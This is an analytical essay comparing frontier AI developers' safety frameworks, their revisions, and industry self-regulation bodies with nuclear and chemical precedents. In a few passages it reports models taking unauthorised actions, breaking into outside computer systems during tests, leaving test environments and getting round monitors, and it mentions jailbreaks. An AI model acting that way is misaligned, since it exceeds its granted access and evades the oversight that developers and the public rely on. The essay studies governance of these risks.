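Vague wording can bring in companies that would not sign a more precise text. The Seoul commitments refer to evaluations by companies' "home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". This allowed American and Chinese developers to agree to the same wording, though neither would probably have accepted testing by the other's government. If the text had named one institute, the promise would have been much easier to check, but fewer companies would have signed.

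The Accord is a less convincing example, since Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it despite its loose wording. That wording also let people read the text very differently. Zuckerberg said that it wasn't meant to be "the only thing that we will ever do" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the pact as deliberately light-touch and notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. If half the parties agree with Sacks, further commitments may not follow.

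A stronger argument against precise wording is that it goes out of date. The models that the White House named in July 2023 were out of date within about a year, and a promise to run a particular chemistry test from that period would be nearly useless now. The EU code's phrase "at least state-of-the-art" is less exact, but the standard it sets rises as methods improve. Companies may also treat a precise number as a maximum. A company told to allow 20 days for testing may allow only 20, even when a strange result calls for 40.

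The EU chairs had to decide whether to include key performance indicators, numerical measures of whether a company is meeting a commitment. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left them out and tightened the reporting duties instead. That was probably right for a young field. A bad indicator would have rewarded companies for hitting a meaningless number, whereas critics can use a report to argue that the company used the wrong test.

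Because testing methods go out of date much faster than the rest of a promise, a drafter can put them in an annex that experts revise every year. Phrases such as "before release", "publish the report" and "an evaluator the company does not own" will mean much the same in five years, so there is little reason to leave them vague. If reluctant companies will accept only one precise term, it should probably be a date for publishing the first outside report, since even a poor report gives critics something specific to challenge.

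## From the shared list to each developer's own framework

The Seoul commitments call for thresholds, safeguards and a point at which to stop, but they let each signatory define these. Two companies could both keep the commitments even if one set its threshold at helping a student make a known poison and the other set it at helping a government laboratory invent a new one.

To turn a phrase like "severe risk from biological weapons" into policy, a company has to decide at least five things: whose misuse to guard against, how much help from a model is too much, which tests would reveal that help, which protections a model that gives too much help must have, and who can hold a model back.

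Some companies had made these decisions before Seoul. METR proposed such a policy in 2023, and a developer first tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic was that first developer, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. METR counts twelve developers with a published policy, so the other nine came later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published a framework or a draft in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, which suggests that the shared commitment mattered most for companies that had not yet written anything.

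### Six frameworks compared

Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version. The last three rows describe texts from 2025.

| Company and version | Main dangers | Form of the thresholds | What follows from crossing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Descriptions of what a model can do, plus a numerical test for the speed of AI progress | Named protections against weapons misuse; for the rest, mostly monitoring, security work and published reports |
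| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself | "High" and "Critical" levels for each danger | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research | "Critical capability levels" for each danger | Stronger security and a review of the remaining risk |
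| Meta, February 2025 | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | High: no release. Critical: development stops |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; advanced autonomy | Four levels from low to critical | Safeguards at the top two levels; a pause if they are not enough |
| xAI, August 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; loss of control | Scores on named tests | The model must score within the limit before release |

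xAI's thresholds are the easiest to check. A model must answer fewer than one in twenty of the forbidden questions put to it, and it must lie less than half the time on a published honesty test called MASK. But a model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass, so a precise threshold is not necessarily a demanding one.

Meta's threshold depends on what other developers do. If a rival has already released a model that makes an attack possible, Meta's model does not "uniquely" enable that attack. Meta could therefore release a model without crossing the threshold, even if the same model would have crossed it a year earlier.

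### Who decides, who checks and who can rewrite

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and how to act on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway.

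At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership (OpenAI). Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, executive officers or people they appoint make the decision. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April 2026, but the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment. In most cases, then, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for the company's revenue.

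Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review, but they require it only in limited circumstances. A full review is required when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits important information. The trust can also ask for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures but doesn't assess whether its decisions were good.

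OpenAI took a different approach in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes arrangements for METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", which lets the company decide when to do so.

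All of these companies can rewrite their frameworks without anyone else's agreement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list the differences from the old version, which gives outsiders a good record of the changes.

Anthropic's framework runs to 21 pages and contains technical detail that six companies would take months to agree on. But a shared list is harder for one signatory to change, and it commits all of them to the same promise. The thresholds in the companies' own frameworks differ, even for the danger that all six cover.

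### Biological weapons in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The table paraphrases their thresholds for this risk. The OpenAI row comes from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the Google DeepMind row follows the September 2025 version of that company's framework.

| | Help for less skilled people | Help for experts |
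|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Significantly helps people with, say, a science degree to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Replaces the world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon |
| **OpenAI** | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a human |
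| **Google DeepMind** | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm at a severe scale | No separate level |

If a model gave a biology graduate reliable instructions for growing and spreading a deadly known pathogen, it would probably cross the first threshold at all three companies. The companies would be less likely to agree about a model that is too error-prone for a graduate but very useful to a team of recent PhDs with several million dollars. Anthropic wrote its second threshold with such a team in mind. OpenAI's second threshold could apply if the team used the model to develop something new. At Google DeepMind, the answer would depend on whether several million dollars counts as "medium" resources.

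The companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its expert threshold, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed date is sensible because a company that compared each model with its predecessor could move from harmless models to very dangerous ones in small steps without ever recording a large increase. But because Anthropic's date is later, some of the help that counts at OpenAI would already be part of Anthropic's baseline.

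The frameworks differ even more in what happens after a model reaches a threshold. At the first threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain filters that block dangerous answers, controls on who can bypass them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft. At the expert threshold, it promises to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and to share policy recommendations with governments. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone. That standard calls for protection that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, with security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

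OpenAI's framework is firmer at this point, at least on paper. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. But the company specifies those safeguards itself, so the length of the halt depends partly on how strict it makes them.

The same model could therefore lead to a halt at one company, extra filters at another and a risk assessment at a third. A government seeking common protection against biological weapons could start by getting the companies to agree on one description of the attacker, the baseline and the amount of help the model gives. That would be much easier than getting them to agree on every safeguard.

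### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

The most disputed revision so far is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger.

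The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The plans include a roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. The careful company in the race model described earlier is in a similar position. Anthropic admits that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

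That admission supports the critics' case. Anthropic withdrew the promise before anyone had tested whether it could be kept. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, a researcher might have joined the company because it had promised to stop. GovAI also worries that other developers will follow and weaken their own frameworks.

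In its defence, Anthropic never claimed that it could not revise the policy, and it warned in the earlier version that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But companies usually publicise their promises and not the exceptions, and a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping is expensive. If a company can withdraw the promise shortly before then, outsiders should treat it as a statement of current intentions.

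In place of the old promise, Anthropic adopted three commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and delay until it can.
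- If a rival has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of the three requires a delay when one serious competitor is careless. That may be the most likely case, since several companies are close together at the frontier. A shared commitment could help most in that case, because the second promise takes effect only once all the leading developers have good safeguards and can prove it. An outside audit of each company, published in enough detail, might supply the "strong evidence" that Anthropic says it needs.

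### Smaller changes in both directions

Anthropic's framework has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes clearly loosened it. In 2024 the company reported completing one round of tests three days late under a rule that required them every three months. The next version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval led to rushed tests, which is plausible. Still, the small breach was visible because the rule was precise, and the company responded partly by relaxing the rule.

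In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its main security standard had to stop, excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The company argued that the danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting round a model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected it. That argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the threat analysis or the approaching release led to the new wording.

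Other changes tightened the policy. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each time it removes something from the public version of a risk report. But the July revision also entitled fewer employees to see the full report, at least 200 people instead of all staff with normal clearance. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the information and its own growth.

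Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that it would cover more risks, including models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The April 2026 version added a new type of capability level and a stricter security standard. The analysis of that version criticises the governance section but judges the version an improvement overall.

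OpenAI moved the other way on manipulation when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company said it would handle the problem through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models (Fortune, 2025). But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU code requires developers to cover. OpenAI (2026) says the new document explains how its practices fit the EU code and California's law. The EU code, a shared text backed by law, thus led OpenAI to restore a subject that it had removed from its own list.

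### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The same revision of OpenAI's framework added a clause that lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

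The clause makes some sense, because if anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents fewer attacks by withholding them, while its filters still annoy customers with harmless questions. But "more protective than the rival's" is a weak limit. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 out of 100 attempts to get dangerous help, and a competitor releases a similar model whose filters stop 50. OpenAI could drop to 60 and still be more protective. A third company with a similar clause could then cite both to justify lowering its own safeguards.

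The condition about overall risk should prevent such a steep drop if OpenAI applies it strictly, but no outsider has to agree with the company's assessment. The public announcement is the most useful safeguard in the clause because critics could dispute OpenAI's reasoning before other companies copied it.

Fortune also reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk but would now consider releasing "high" risk models with protections. That change is smaller than it sounds, because the earlier framework measured the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels measure what a model can do before them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a stronger criticism. It praises the clearer structure and the attention to risks inside the company but argues that the text "isn’t much of a commitment". The framework mostly lists kinds of safeguard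 without stating how confident OpenAI must be that they work.

A clause like this can weaken or strengthen a developer's obligations. OpenAI's allows it to do less when a rival is careless, while one of Anthropic's requires it to do more when its rivals are careful. Drafters of a shared commitment could ask every signatory to publish any such clause and to notify the others before using it. This would take the companies little effort and would give the other signatories time to object.

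### What happens when a model reaches the threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time. It announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model, and that it was pausing some work on the model (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described tighter security for research environments and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

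On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company set out the safeguards it would need for release.

OpenAI slowed a valuable product and paid for more monitoring because of a threshold it had defined sixteen months earlier. But it worked out what "Critical" safeguards meant while the model was delayed, when it had the strongest reason to choose ones it could finish quickly. A company can reduce this problem by writing the safeguards for the next level before any model is close to it. Anthropic once promised to do roughly that, but dropped the rule in March 2025 as unnecessarily complex.

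Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been harder to apply. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, companies normally triple both the computation they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of gains into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the increase.

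On 8 July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not apply if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose AI doubled the output of research teams while a chip shortage held back their experiments, so that the overall rate of progress stayed the same. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even if researchers depended heavily on AI by then, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration.

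The August risk report covered models as of 15 July, a week after this change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

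Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document dated the day before had judged Anthropic's newest model not to have met it. Both can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction. The distinction matters because the policy ties compulsory outside review to a "highly capable" model, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met and still argue that no existing model triggers the review.

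### Grading the frameworks

METR's comparison sorts passages from the policies by subject, such as thresholds, security, testing, conditions for stopping and accountability. It shows which companies promise what, but it does not grade them. A vague sentence on outside review gets an entry just as a detailed procedure does.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

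The 52% means that nearly half the available marks were for things no developer did well, so a shared commitment that only combined the best current practices would still fall far short of what the researchers wanted. Numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear thresholds for pausing development were among the items commonly missing.

The low marks may partly reflect how young the field is. An aircraft maker can use data from millions of flight hours to estimate the chance that an engine fails, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics. A company that invented a precise probability might score better without being any safer. Low marks on the pausing criterion are harder to excuse, because a company can describe in words the conditions under which it would pause. OpenAI and Meta have done so to some degree.

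The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their conduct as well as their policies. In its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall mark, a C+. Both exercises came before the 2026 revisions. Anthropic's new version would probably lose marks for dropping the firm promise to pause and gain some for its regular risk reports and outside reviews. A single score would hide these opposing changes, so the separate criteria are more useful to a reader who cares mainly about one of them.

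### Steps companies took alone in 2026

Developers made several of the most cautious decisions of 2026 outside their written frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training unreleased models for several weeks over the summer after its models took unauthorised actions. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it if the run uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

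On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

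Nine months earlier, Anthropic had argued that a company pausing alone might make the world less safe. The two positions are compatible if the pause is short enough for the company to stay near the front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and argues only for slowing down. He also thinks good practices spread without an agreement. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, but rivals can check it against their own recruiting.

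Anthropic has not yet made these steps part of its framework. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time, but two days after his essay Anthropic still listed the July version as current. The company had earlier planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Until Anthropic writes the 14-day wait into the policy, it can shorten or abandon the wait without recording a change.

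In September, Microsoft on its own published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for how its models should behave (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

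The rule about failing a task deals with much the same problem as the Accord's clause on unintended access. It is also fairly easy to test. An evaluator could give a model a hundred tasks that it can finish only by breaking a stated rule, and count how often the model gives up instead.

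## Bodies that maintain shared rules, in AI and in older industries

A company can revise its own framework whenever its leaders agree, but often nobody is in charge of revising a shared list of commitments. For example, Inflection is still listed as a signatory to the 2023 White House commitments, although Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff eight months after it signed. The administration that hosted the text has left office, and the companies never chose anyone else to maintain it.

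Shared commitments can also weaken in ways that are harder to notice. Each company interprets a vague phrase in its own way, and after two years the interpretations may have little in common. New developers reach the frontier and nobody asks them to sign. A test stops being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks.

A standing body with staff and some authority can deal with these problems. It can write technical guidance, so that "red-teaming" means roughly the same work at every company, and update it as methods change. It can pass on warnings, so that when one developer finds a prompt that gets past its filters, the others can try it on their own models the same day. It can also admit and expel members, and the power to expel matters because outsiders learn little from a membership that no company can lose.

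### The Frontier Model Forum

AI's main standing body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and those six were still its only members in June 2026, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), a statement to Congress by the Forum's executive director. All of them except Microsoft and Amazon have signed the Accord. If the Forum wrote guidance for the Accord's audits, those two companies would help write it even though they haven't signed, while Nvidia and xAI, which have signed but aren't Forum members, would have no say.

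Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains that members' fees fund the Forum and their representatives make up its operating board. Unlike an ordinary trade association, the Forum has a policy against lobbying. It has been slow to bring in outsiders. The founding announcement, Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, promised that within months the Forum would have an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". A 2024 version of the governance page still promised the board, but the current version doesn't mention it.

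The Forum's membership rules define a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer releasing a model today would only have to beat models that were already in wide use in December 2025. xAI and several Chinese developers would probably pass, so the capability test can't be the main reason the Forum has stayed so small.

The 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires applicants to publish guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, and to show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. They must support outside evaluations and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The Forum does not appear to have published any procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and the board that would have to decide is made up of that member and its competitors. When models from several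 members got into outside computer systems during tests in 2026, the Forum announced no penalty.

The Forum's influence therefore depends mostly on its advice. In 2025 it published technical reports on carrying out a company safety framework, including how to test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. Members can ignore this advice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since the report on thresholds came out, but they still describe the would-be maker of a biological weapon differently.

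Meserole also told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. That amount is useful to a university laboratory, but small compared with the cost of training a single frontier model.

### What the members tell one another

The Forum's most distinctive work is a private channel for warnings. All its members signed an agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

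- **Vulnerabilities**, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) or a way to corrupt training data.
- **Threats**, such as the identity and methods of a group trying to break into a developer's systems.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as evidence that a new model can help with a biological weapon, attack computer networks or act on its own in dangerous ways.

Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. Before the agreement, the Forum tested the idea by arranging for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

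In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test questions for "dual-use" prompts, such as those that both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might type. It planned to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

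The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members shared or how long a typical warning took to arrive. The Forum could publish both numbers without revealing the contents of the warnings. It could also publish how many members had contributed, because a voluntary channel lets a company read other members' warnings while withholding its own embarrassing ones.

Since then, the Forum has focused on governments. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described how a developer might tell an agency about a new capability or early red-teaming results, and called for clearer legal protection for companies that do so. Meserole repeated the request in June, mentioning competition law and export controls. He also advised Congress to strengthen existing channels because that would be faster than "standing up new institutions from scratch", though by September three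 of the Forum's six members were planning a new institution.

### A direct arrangement between two companies

Companies can also deal with each other directly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics behind that cryptography. The newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics and don't share them.

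The companies told the US government about the discoveries and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also made two promises. Each will move its own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, starting with critical systems. Each is also adding safeguards to stop its models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

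These findings are a clear example of a "capability of concern", but the statement doesn't mention the Forum. The two companies had good reasons to act alone. A secret that could weaken bank transfers is safer when fewer people know it, and two legal teams can agree on a short statement faster than six can. The promise to migrate has a date, which the Accord lacked when the companies signed it. Outsiders can also check part of the promise, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which kind of encryption the server offers.

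More companies need to make the promise about safeguards. If Google's or xAI's next model can find the same flaws and will explain them to anyone who asks, the filters at Anthropic and OpenAI will achieve little. Anthropic concedes in the statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. A body like the Forum could describe to its members the requests that models should refuse, without circulating the flaws themselves, and ask each member to confirm that its filters catch those requests.

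### Peer inspection in nuclear power

The standard example of successful self-regulation comes from the American nuclear industry. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced engineers and operators on loan from other companies, who can recognize a badly run control room and watch the staff at work for around two weeks. INPO then grades the plant. The industry's chief executives see the grades at their annual meeting, but the public does not. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought the embarrassment of a poor grade in front of one's peers was one of INPO's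 strongest tools.

A bad grade also raises a utility's insurance premiums, because the mutual insurer that the utilities own takes the grades into account when it sets them. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, so each utility has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

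Rees's best-known case shows how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relied on the government. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and this peer pressure soon forced out the top executives.

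The evidence that INPO made reactors safer is suggestive at best. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and American reactors went from producing about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 to about 91% in 2010. But all operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The regulator's tighter rules after Three Mile Island and operators' decades of added experience could also explain the improvement. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's teams nor government inspectors had noticed the damage, which had been developing for years.

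### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry adopted its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. Nash compared such codes across American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

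Many chemical companies never joined, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox did this in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using government data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that they had sampled about 1,500 companies and allowed for each plant's size and products. Members reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the rest of the industry. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

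A comparison like this can mislead if companies that expected trouble cutting pollution were also more eager to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used factors that shouldn't affect a plant's pollution, such as the characteristics of its owner's other plants, to predict whether the owner would join, and then used those predictions to estimate the effect of membership.

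They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to that of a similar non-member plant. Pollution was falling across the industry, so members' emissions could still have fallen, but by less. If a non-member plant had cut its pollution from 100 to 80, a comparable member would have cut it to about 93.

The exact figure is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, put the increase in air pollution relative to output at 7% to 9% in some calculations. Plants also report their own releases, so if Responsible Care led members to measure more thoroughly, they would look dirtier than they were. Still, two studies with different methods found no sign that the programme reduced pollution.

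The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership cut the likelihood of a serious accident by more than two-thirds. A serious accident was defined as one that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. Such accidents are rare, so the estimate rests on far fewer events than the one for pollution.

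The most likely explanation for the difference is who bears the harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from toxic releases falls on people who live nearby. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A code with no penalties can help a company do what is already in its interest, because it passes on good methods and gives the safety manager an argument to use at budget time. It helps much less when ignoring it would save the company money.

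A weak code may also attract the wrong members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses the danger that heavy polluters have the most to gain from membership if joining demands little and nobody checks compliance. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes and found tentative evidence that the threat of expulsion helps keep such companies out.

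From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The pollution and accident figures above stop in 2001 or earlier, so they only cover the programme before this requirement. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, it is unclear how much of that cut, if any, is due to the programme.

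### Which of the conditions hold for AI

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US operator | Part of the industry | Six developers |
| Inspection on site | Yes, by peers | Optional | No |
| Cost of a bad result | Higher premiums, embarrassment before peers | Little | None announced |
| Regulator that can stop operations | Yes | Only for breaking the law, and most of the pollution was legal | Not at federal level in the US |
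| Members pay for one another's disasters | Yes, by law | Through reputation | Through reputation |
| Direct competition | Little at first | Yes | Yes |

The Forum looks much more like early Responsible Care than like INPO. Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that it should do best with dangers that hurt the developers themselves. These include theft of model weights and distillation, which both give a rival the benefit of a company's investment, and jailbreaks that produce embarrassing headlines. The Forum's channel covers most of these dangers, and members probably use it for them. Help with making a biological weapon is more like pollution, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm. A voluntary body is likely to achieve little against that kind of danger unless somebody adds a penalty.

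Competition is an obstacle to peer inspection among AI companies, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so an engineer from another company could walk through the control room without learning anything that would win customers. An engineer from OpenAI could learn a lot by spending two weeks inside Anthropic. But INPO survived when many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. AI companies could also use inspectors from outside the industry, as some have begun to do, though they would lose some of the peer pressure that Rees thought so important.

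The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could learn from emergency shutdowns and other small failures without waiting for another meltdown. AI developers also have plenty of small failures, such as models that leave their test environments or get round a monitor. A body that collected these from every member in the same format could compare rates between companies and show each chief executive where their own company stood. This would not need a new law, but members would have to be willing to count their failures in the same way.

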